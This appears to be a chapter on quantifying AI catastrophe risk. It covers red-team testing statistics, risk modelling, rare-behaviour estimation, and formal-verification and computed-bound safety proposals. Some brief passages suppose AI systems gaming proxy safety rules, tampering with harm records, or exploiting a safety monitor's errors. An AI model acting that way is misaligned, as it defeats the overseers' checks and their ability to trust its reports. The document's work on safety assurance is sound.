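If a regulator adopted Stuart Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year, developers would have to show that their models met it. The most direct evidence is a long run of tests without a failure, and simple statistics give the lowest failure probability that such a run can support.

### What 3,000 failed attempts rule out

In the invented example, experts made 3,000 attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and all of them failed. Suppose that every attempt had the same chance, *p*, of getting past the safeguards, and that the attempts were independent of each other. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a clean run would be very unlikely. For an upper bound with 95% confidence, one finds the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

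(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If an event never occurs in n independent attempts, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability at about 3/n. For 3,000 attempts, the bound is 0.1% per attempt. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 attempts can't show that.

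To get from a successful attempt to a catastrophe, the developer needs two more numbers, and the test supplies neither. Assume that people make 10,000 hostile attempts a year, and that each success has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. The upper bound on the yearly risk is then:

0.001 × 10,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.01, or about 1%

A lower limit requires proportionally more attempts:

| Limit on yearly risk | Clean attempts needed |
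|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |

A thousand experts who each made 100 attempts a day would need 82 years to reach 3 billion.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% changes the 3 in the formula to 6.9, so the developer needs 2.3 times as many attempts. Making the limit ten times lower requires ten times as many. For a developer that relies on testing, the choice of risk tolerance therefore affects the number of attempts needed much more than the choice of confidence level does.

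### Attackers who learn and models that change

The rule of three fails if the attempts are not independent. Suppose the testers reworded each of 30 ideas 100 times, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together. The developer then has 30 independent results instead of 3,000, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 9.5%. If real attackers succeeded that often, about 950 of their 10,000 attempts would work, and the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 61%, far above 1%. This figure is the worst case that the test leaves open rather than a forecast.

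Real attackers also learn from refusals and share what they learn. Their hundredth attempt may be much better than their first, and once somebody posts a working trick, nearly every later attempt may succeed. The average success rate before release is therefore a poor predictor of the rate afterwards.

The model can change as well. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications run on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. The application's owner can't freeze the system it tested.

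Even a repair can make earlier results unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that fixing one fault in a program may introduce another, with no limit to how much worse the new one could be. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. An AI developer that blocks a newly discovered attack has the same problem.

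### The limits of testing for aircraft software

Aircraft engineers faced these large numbers decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

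The two NASA researchers also asked whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive an input but that engineers can test quickly. A system that receives one input an hour in use, but is tested ten times a second, would need about 32 years of testing instead of more than a million.

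AI safeguards partly fit this exception. Ten thousand hostile attempts a year is about one every 53 minutes, but a developer can run thousands of automated attempts at once. At a cent each, 3 billion attempts would cost $30 million, which a leading AI company could afford. But someone, or more likely another AI model, would have to check 3 billion answers. A checker that missed nine in ten harmful answers would make the bound ten times weaker. And if no automated attack resembled what a patient human expert would try, 3 billion failed attempts would be weak evidence that the expert would fail too.

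### What prior knowledge adds

A developer usually knows something about its safeguards before testing them. Littlewood and Strigini account for this with Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. They first consider someone with no prior opinion about a program. After the program has run for any period without a failure, that person should give it a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without one. They would therefore have to observe a billion hours without a failure before giving the program a 50% chance of completing another billion.

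Strong prior beliefs shorten the test only by supplying most of the confidence it would otherwise have to provide. In another of their examples, someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand must practically believe in the million hours before the test starts.

Suppose the AI developer begins with a 50% belief that its safeguards are perfect. What the 3,000 failures add depends on what it thinks an imperfect safeguard would look like:

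- If any failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, most flaws would have shown up in the test. The average yearly risk falls to about 1 in 900,000, with the same assumptions about attackers as before.
- If an imperfect safeguard would let through 1 attempt in 100,000, the test would probably miss the flaw. The average yearly risk is then about 1 in 20,000.

Both cases use the same evidence and the same initial 50%, yet their results differ more than fortyfold, and neither is close to 1 in 100 million. The developer would have to justify its assumption about hidden flaws, which is hard because nobody has seen them.

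A good track record is one possible justification. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* previous projects, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession again. After eight safe releases, the chance that the ninth is safe would be 90%. Even that estimate holds only if the next project resembles the earlier ones, but frontier developers usually try to build something more capable than before.

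These limits influenced regulation. Littlewood and Strigini quote certification guidance for airliner software that gave no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could support one. A later international standard, IEC 61508, also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate statistically, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

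A developer might still reach a tiny number by combining tests with theory and expert judgement. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a number can mislead even when everyone has calculated carefully, because the argument behind it may contain a mistake. They divide the probability of a catastrophe, X, according to whether the argument is sound, A:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

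A safety report gives only P(X | A), the risk if its own argument is sound. Suppose a developer puts that at 1 in 100 million a year. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that the yearly risk would be 1% if it were flawed. The possibility of a flaw adds:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

The total is about a thousand times the developer's figure. Improving the original calculation would hardly help, since even a result of 1 in a trillion would leave the total at 1 in 100,000. To keep the extra risk below 1 in 100 million, the chance of a serious flaw would have to be less than 1 in a million.

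A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably an underestimate that favors the developer. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or transcription.

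"Probing the Improbable" uses the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva as its test case, but it also discusses an earlier particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Physicists had calculated that the chance of the Brookhaven collider producing a form of matter that would destroy the Earth was below 1 in 500 million per year of operation. The calculation had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would make the whole argument about 0.3% likely to be wrong. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. It relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe that.

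Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected calculation put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. Experts had missed a real flaw, but it didn't mean the collider was dangerous. This makes the 1% in the AI example the hardest figure to defend. It might be far too high for a collider and too low for an AI model that people are actively trying to misuse.

Ord and colleagues answer several objections. One is that a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. They reply that this is true of a 50% estimate, but that an estimate of 1 in 100 million can rise far more than it can fall. Another objection is that their own argument might be flawed. They reply that someone who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should still add 1 in a million to the developer's estimate, which is a hundred times the original figure.

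The most serious objection is that no argument is infallible, so nobody could show that a risk is tiny. One reply is that a second, independent argument helps a lot. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the risk would be 1% in that case, the possibility adds only 1 in 100 million to the total risk.

But two AI safety arguments may share a mistake, for instance by relying on the same tests. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared mistake would again add 1 in a million. Littlewood and Strigini report a similar problem in software, where engineers had hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Experiments found that combining such programs helped much less than it would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for every team.

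*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts that have to judge dangerous experiments. It mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. When the claimed probability is that small, the chance that the physicist has made a mistake is practically the only thing a judge needs to consider.

### Modelling the path to harm

A developer can divide the path to a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each one, instead of testing the whole system until it fails. Nuclear engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment. A 1975 US study of reactor accidents was the first to use it on a large scale.

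*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes that assessors go systematically through a model's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and systems it can use, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from these features to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible. They then place each risk in a band and record their assumptions. This process makes hazards harder to overlook, but it can't put an upper bound on the total risk, because the bands depend on judgement and leave out any hazard that nobody identifies.

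SaferAI, the French nonprofit that proposed turning a risk tolerance into test thresholds, has tried to quantify the steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading state agencies. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, the number of attacks per attacker each year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. It first estimates these without AI, then estimates how they would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two tests of hacking ability.

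Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and revised them after a discussion. Language models playing experts supplied the estimates for the other scenarios. The researchers then used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values at random from each expert's range thousands of times, to get a spread of possible yearly losses.

AI raised the expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing, and lowered them in two. The decreases are somewhat doubtful. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates had, and this alone lowered the average.

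In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Once the estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' results for how much AI increased the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently having ignored the latter. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

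Biological risk is even harder to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected harm much as the bioweapon example does, by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. For cybercrime, it starts from an estimate of about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological attacks, it found the evidence too thin to support a number. Nobody can yet supply inputs like the example's 10,000 attempts and 1 in 1,000 chance with much confidence.

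Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, discussed these methods with 22 experts and found two problems that make a risk look smaller than it is. One is that modellers can cover only some of the possible scenarios, so many of their results are lower bounds, but showing that a risk is below a limit requires an upper bound.

Modellers also tend to treat the steps of an attack as independent. Suppose an attack has five steps, and attackers using an AI model have a 10% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000. But a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If attackers who could complete one step could complete them all, the chance would be 10%. An attack with five steps has ten pairs of steps that might be related, and this rises to 45 with ten steps, so estimating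 every relationship soon becomes impractical. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one did, though experts may find that difficult to judge.

Asking more experts doesn't remove these problems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several rounds. The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information if organisations took no additional precautions. Such a ranking can help a government set priorities, but it doesn't put an upper bound on any risk. Some experts also said that their ratings of harm to AI systems themselves reflected doubts about the question more than a view of the risk's importance.

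### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

Other researchers have focused on the first number in the example, the chance that a model gives a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from the fact that a model may refuse a question 999 times and answer it the next, so a refusal doesn't show how close the model came to answering.

The researchers measured the chance of a harmful answer to each of several hundred questions. They then fitted a straight line, on a suitable logarithmic scale, to the ten highest chances. The line shows how the highest chance grows with the number of questions, so extending it gives a forecast for a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

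This method gets much more information from a test with no failures than the rule of three does. But the researchers tested its forecasts only on sets up to a thousand times larger than the original, and going from 3,000 attempts to 3 billion is a millionfold increase. They expect the method to extend further, and it may, but nobody has checked it at that scale. They also assumed that later questions would come from the same source as the test questions and that attackers would not adapt.

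Several methods from 2026 estimate rare behaviour directly. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with ordinary sampling, a behaviour that occurs once in a million runs takes about a million runs to appear. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to avoid needing so many runs. Researchers take answers from an altered model that misbehaves often, then correct for how much less likely the original model is to give each one.

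For example, an altered model might give a harmful answer 1 time in 10, and the original 1 time in a million. A thousand answers from the altered model would include about 100 harmful ones. Each is 100,000 times less likely to come from the original, so it counts as 1/100,000 of an answer. The total is then 0.001, and dividing it by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in a million. However, the estimate will be too low if the altered model never produces some kinds of harmful answer that the original can.

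In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered one, and repeatedly shift their effort to partial answers that seem to be heading towards harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a search through a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and calls the method "diagnostic rather than defensive".

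These methods could make the 3 billion attempts unnecessary for a known set of questions. They can estimate how often a model will fail on those questions, but they can't predict which questions an inventive attacker will ask next year, or how many harmful answers will lead to deaths.

### Decisions that rough numbers can support

Risk managers often have to act on imprecise and disputed probabilities, since doing nothing also carries risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the Challenger disaster, in which engineers warned against the launch without large statistical trials to rely on.

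Murray and colleagues add that publishing a number lets experts see exactly where they disagree. If one expects 100 capable attackers and another expects 10,000, they can look for evidence of how many there are.

A rough model can also be used to compare precautions, even if its estimate of total risk is badly wrong. Suppose the developer in the example could cut hostile attempts from 10,000 to 1,000 a year by banning suspicious users. That would lower the bound on yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%. Achieving the same reduction by testing would take another 27,000 clean test attempts. The comparison holds whether a successful attempt has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, because that chance affects both options equally. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that the same precaution may be best under two models that give very different estimates of damage.

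The British nuclear industry dealt with weak evidence by limiting the claims that could be made for software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, its guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the software seemed. If a plant needed to be safer than that, its designers had to add separate safety mechanisms. An AI developer could likewise limit its claims about its safeguards to what its tests support, and reduce the remaining risk by other means.

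A lower bound on a model's risk can be enough for a regulator to refuse permission. If the risk from three well-understood kinds of attack already exceeds the legal limit, the regulator does not need to estimate the rest. If that risk is within the limit, the developer still has to account for attacks that nobody has modelled.

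## Guarantees by proof and by computed bounds

Tests and risk models can both miss an attack that nobody tried or imagined. A mathematical proof can cover every case. Some researchers therefore want developers to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, or at least to compute an upper limit on its chance of causing harm.

### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is "the only path" to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at most mental tasks. They reason that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one, so a small, trusted program can check a proof from an AI system that nobody trusts or understands.

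Their plan relies on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a formal specification. Special hardware would run only this kind of software. If a terrorist group tried to design and release a virus, the design program would withhold any design it could not prove safe for people, data-centre chips would not run uncertified AI programs, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would not work without a proof of safety.

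In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gives a small example of a proof that establishes more than any number of successful tests could. An automated method extracted the algorithm from a neural network that had learned to add and expressed it as ordinary code. Tegmark's group then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones that were not in the training data.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect most powerful systems of the future to be ordinary code too, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily. This extrapolates a long way from addition, and a language model's abilities may not reduce to any program short enough for people to understand or for a computer to verify.

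Tegmark and Omohundro write that proof is the only path that *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI, which is close to true by definition if a guarantee means a proof. The claim doesn't imply that such a proof exists, or that every system without one will end in disaster. They do think disaster is likely without a proof, because malicious AGIs would probably find any weakness that a proof had not ruled out.

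In the talk, Tegmark proposes making AGI illegal unless it has quantitative safety bounds, and compares this with the rules for selling drugs. The comparison supports bounds better than it supports proofs, since drug regulators rely on statistical evidence from clinical trials.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make a broader proposal that accepts a bound on the probability of harm as well as a full proof. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Above some level of risk, they would make developers demonstrate a guarantee built from three components:

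- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- The **safety specification** is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** is the procedure that produces a checkable proof or bound showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Together they support a conclusion of this form:

*In world model M, the chance that the system violates specification S is at most ε.*

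ε (epsilon) is a small number, such as one of the numerical limits that researchers have proposed for catastrophe. If the verifier proves that a violation is impossible, ε is zero. The verifier's conclusion is about the world model, M, so it applies to the real world only as far as M describes it correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require M to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. Ideally, in their view, society would choose the specification's risk criteria by collective deliberation.

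They rank ways of building each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Some representative levels are:

| Component | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | 1: a trained simulator whose workings are opaque | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| Safety specification (levels 0–7) | 2: plain-language rules that an opaque AI system interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | 7: a complete formal statement of everything people might want |
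| Verifier (levels 0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proved upper limit on the chance of failure |

Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The 3,000 failed attempts to get help with a biological weapon would be at level 1, or level 2 if they followed a standard set of tests. A high level for one component can't make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator is rigorous, but the simulator may be wrong.

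### A pump with a proved dose limit

A hypothetical hospital pump shows how the components fit together. An AI system decides how much painkiller a patient gets each hour. A few lines of ordinary software between the AI system and the pump reduce any dose above 2 milligrams to 2 milligrams.

The specification is that the patient's body must never contain more than 10 milligrams of the drug. The world model is that the body clears at least 20% of the drug every hour, after which the pump adds the next dose. The patient starts with none.

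The proof takes one step. If the body contains at most 10 milligrams at the start of an hour, the amount after the next dose is at most:

0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10

The limit holds at the start, and if it holds in one hour, it holds in the next, so it always holds. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI system chooses doses, so the limit would hold even if the system were a huge neural network or were trying to poison the patient.

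Suppose a patient with kidney disease clears only 10% an hour. If the AI system keeps requesting the maximum dose, the seventh dose takes the patient over 10 milligrams, and the amount then climbs towards 20. The proof contains no mistake, but the world model had the wrong clearance rate for this patient. The model also doesn't cover an extra dose that a nurse injects by hand.

The hospital could improve the model by including patients who clear the drug slowly. If 1 in 10,000 patients clear less than 20% an hour, the guarantee becomes a chance of overdose of at most 1 in 10,000 per patient. To support the same figure by testing alone, with 95% confidence, the hospital would need about 30,000 patients in a row without an overdose. The proof makes better use of medical data but still depends on it, because someone has to measure how quickly many patients clear the drug to establish that only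 1 in 10,000 are too slow.

### What a proof about biological weapons would need

For the developer in the biological-weapon example, a natural specification is that the model never gives anyone significant help in making such a weapon. Before a verifier could prove this, the developer would have to formalise at least:

- which answers count as significant help, given that a sentence that means nothing to a novice might solve an expert's last problem
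- what readers might do with an answer, including combining it with textbooks or with the model's answers to harmless-looking questions
- enough biology to determine which materials and instructions are dangerous
- every conversation that the model could have

A model that reads text in fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000 could receive 10^5,000 different questions that are 1,000 fragments long. The developer couldn't check them one by one and would need a proof about the network as a whole.

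Alternatively, the user could see only answers that a separate checker has approved, much as the pump's software limits each dose. Dalrymple and colleagues favour this arrangement. The checker would only have to assess one answer at a time, but it would still need a definition of significant help and a model of the biology.

Dalrymple and colleagues count a narrower guarantee, DNA synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", among the easier early goals. A manufacturer could store a list of forbidden sequences and prove that its machine never produces a match, without modelling the human body. This would hinder an attacker, although the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

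The same researchers also describe a more ambitious screening system, which would reject any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or toxin. This system would need a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

### Models of biology and people

Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology "do not have anything like complete symbolic rule sets". Even with complete rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, such as the state of the cells a molecule will enter. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proofs about the effects of biological molecules would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and that around 40% of human RNA is still unexplained.

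Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They note that even a perfect model of physics could not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells, which must come from observation, with cautious allowances for what is unknown. They also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate.

The proposed world model allows a set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting what people will do, and the verifier must show that the system is safe under each one. For instance, the hospital could assume that nurses add anywhere from 0 to 1 milligram an hour by hand, and lower the pump's cap from 2 milligrams to 1. The 10-milligram limit would then hold whatever the nurses did within that range.

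This works less well against deliberate misuse. If the model covers everything readers are capable of doing, it includes a reader who wants a weapon, and many ordinary biology answers will fail the check. The guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse if the model leaves that reader out.

Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the general objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. They give a simple formula for this. If the model has at most a probability *e* of being wrong at each step, a guarantee proved for *n* steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least:

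(1 − e)ⁿ

For the pump, a 1 in 10,000 chance of error each hour would leave only 42% confidence in the guarantee after a year. The formula accounts for the possibility that the argument is flawed, but it also shows how accurate a world model must be for a long-term guarantee to be of much use.

They also argue that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. If so, accurate models of the world must be possible, because the AI system would need one. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while the verifier has to bound the results of all of them. It also doesn't apply to a model that supplies one missing fact to a human who does the planning.

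Their best reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least requires writing them down. A regulator could see that the pump's guarantee assumes 20% clearance and ask whether that holds for kidney patients. Test results also depend on assumptions, such as that real attackers resemble the testers, but these are easier to overlook. Still, a developer that calls its evidence a guarantee is claiming more than a developer that reports test results, so it needs better support for its assumptions.

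Critics of formal verification often cite the halting problem, the result that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Omohundro told Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that "we don't need to verify general software", because engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. The pump's designers, for example, made its software simple enough for a one-line proof.

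That answer is good for software but weak for biology, because nobody designed the human body to be easy to verify. Another commenter, a self-described "great proponent of proof-carrying code", still found the proposals Dickson criticised "wildly unrealistic".

### Defining harm

The safety specification would still pose a problem even if scientists had a perfect model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but checking this would need a reliable way to read beliefs from inside a neural network.

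Developers often use a proxy for harm, something that is easier to define and usually accompanies it. For example, a rule might forbid any answer that names an organism on a list of pathogens. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An AI system under strong pressure to be helpful could learn to describe the organism without naming it. The verifier would then correctly certify that the system obeyed the rule, even though the rule no longer prevented harm.

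Some specifications are easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can define a collision, for example, but not exactly what it means for a car's software to recognise a pedestrian correctly. "Significant help" with a weapon is hard to specify even for a whole system, because no comparable physical event marks it, at least until someone has built the weapon.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI could propose specifications and find cases where two of them conflict. Both points are reasonable, but testers can work without a formal definition. A biologist who reads an answer may recognise dangerous help without being able to say in general what makes it dangerous, whereas a proof can rely only on what someone has written down.

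### The falling cost of proof

The effort required used to be another reason to doubt that proof could work on a large scale. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the "gargantuan effort" people put into verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system. AI has since made proof much less laborious.

Mathematicians now write proofs in languages such as Lean, which let a computer check every logical step. Fifteen people spent six years translating the proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem into a form a computer could check. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that an AI-assisted project involving Tsinghua University did the same for that theorem and three others in seven months. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its Claude model took 11 days to produce the proof, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of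 code* (Udinmwen, 2026).

In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The Feit–Thompson theorem is only one part of this classification. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Machine checking can also catch mistakes that experts have missed. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work exposed a problem in a published argument, which they got around by another route.

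Software verification has made similar progress. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs previously took experts years. These results matter directly for AI safety because a developer with fewer bugs in its software is less likely to have its models stolen.

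Omohundro was therefore right to expect AI to become very good at proving theorems by about 2026. But faster proving doesn't resolve the objections about world models and specifications. Mathematicians had defined finite simple groups long before AI agents worked on them, and a processor's instructions determine what compiled code does. Nobody has an equally exact definition of an answer that significantly helps someone make a weapon. If a developer formalises that idea badly, AI will produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

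Ammann recognises this in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need to audit those most carefully. AI can help draft them, but no program can check whether a specification matches what people want in the way that Lean can check whether a proof follows from its premises.

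Even the objection about cost still partly stands. The recent successes concern mathematics and code that people or AI agents wrote as readable steps, while a frontier model is an enormous network of numbers that nobody designed to be verifiable. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves them quickly in every case. Quick proofs may still be possible for systems built to be easy to verify, but that is of little help to a developer that has already trained its network.

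Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. One reason is that verified tools could not compete with generally capable AI, so a developer that offered only such tools would probably lose its customers.

### A computed bound on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, try to do without a single trusted world model and a hand-written definition of harm. Their system considers many theories of the world at once and computes a limit on the chance that a particular action will cause harm. It needs four inputs:

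1. a set of theories, each of which predicts what the system will observe and how likely an action is to cause harm
2. a prior probability for each theory
3. the observations so far
4. the proposed action and the situation in which an agent would take it

The researchers compare the theories to a committee of wise people, exactly one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could be disastrous if the member who is right is in the minority. If all the members are equally credible, the safe course is to listen to whoever predicts the most harm, because the true risk can't be higher than that prediction. If their credibility varies, the committee can ignore the least credible members.

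The system measures each theory's plausibility with Bayes' rule. A theory's probability after the observations is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of those observations if the theory is true. The system then ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory only if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

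Suppose the true theory had a prior probability *P*, and α is smaller than δ × P, where δ (delta) is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The theorem then states that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, this holds at every step and for every action:

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm among the theories kept

Here is an invented case with four theories, which all had a prior probability of 25%:

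| Theory | Probability after the observations | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 8% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 50% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by probability, is about 3%. With α at 5%, the system drops D and keeps the other three theories, so its limit is 20%, and the guarantee holds with a probability of at least about 80% (1 − 0.05/0.25). With α at 1%, it keeps all four theories, so the limit rises to 50%, and the guarantee holds with a probability of at least about 96%.

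The method produces both a limit on risk and a level of confidence in that limit, which few of the proposed standards do. Higher confidence requires a looser limit. If the law allowed at most a 5% chance of harm, a system that used the average would approve this action, while the cautious method would block it at either setting.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations of an unchanging world. With enough observations, the true theory becomes the most plausible. The system can then multiply each theory's probability by the chance of harm that theory predicts, and rely on the theory with the highest product. But the theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and an agent that acts on the world changes what it observes later.

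### What the bound assumes

Both theorems require the true theory to be on the list with a prior probability above zero. That is easy to arrange for a game but very hard for human society. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory, but gives each theory a smaller prior probability. If the true theory has a prior of 1 in a million, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 1 in 20 million. The system then has to keep some very implausible theories, and one of them will often predict a disaster.

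Calculating the probabilities exactly would also take far too much computation. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them, which brings back some of the uncertainty the theorem was meant to remove. They ask how to be sure that the agent proposing the actions has not learned to exploit mistakes in the estimates.

The developer doesn't have to write a formal definition of harm, but the system must learn about harm from some source of data, which the researchers leave to future work. Suppose one theory predicts when harm *occurs* and another predicts when someone *records* it. As long as the records are accurate, no observation can distinguish the two theories. An agent might then discover that it can tamper with the records. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the system can try to prevent it, because the system will still be considering that theory when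 the first opportunity to tamper arises.

The researchers tested the method on an "exploding bandit", a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten slot machines. The payouts depend on a hidden row of ten zeros and ones, and each of the 1,024 possible rows is one theory. A payout above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the game, so the agent has to learn which machines pay well while avoiding those that pay too much. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and the agent played 10,000 games with each safeguard.

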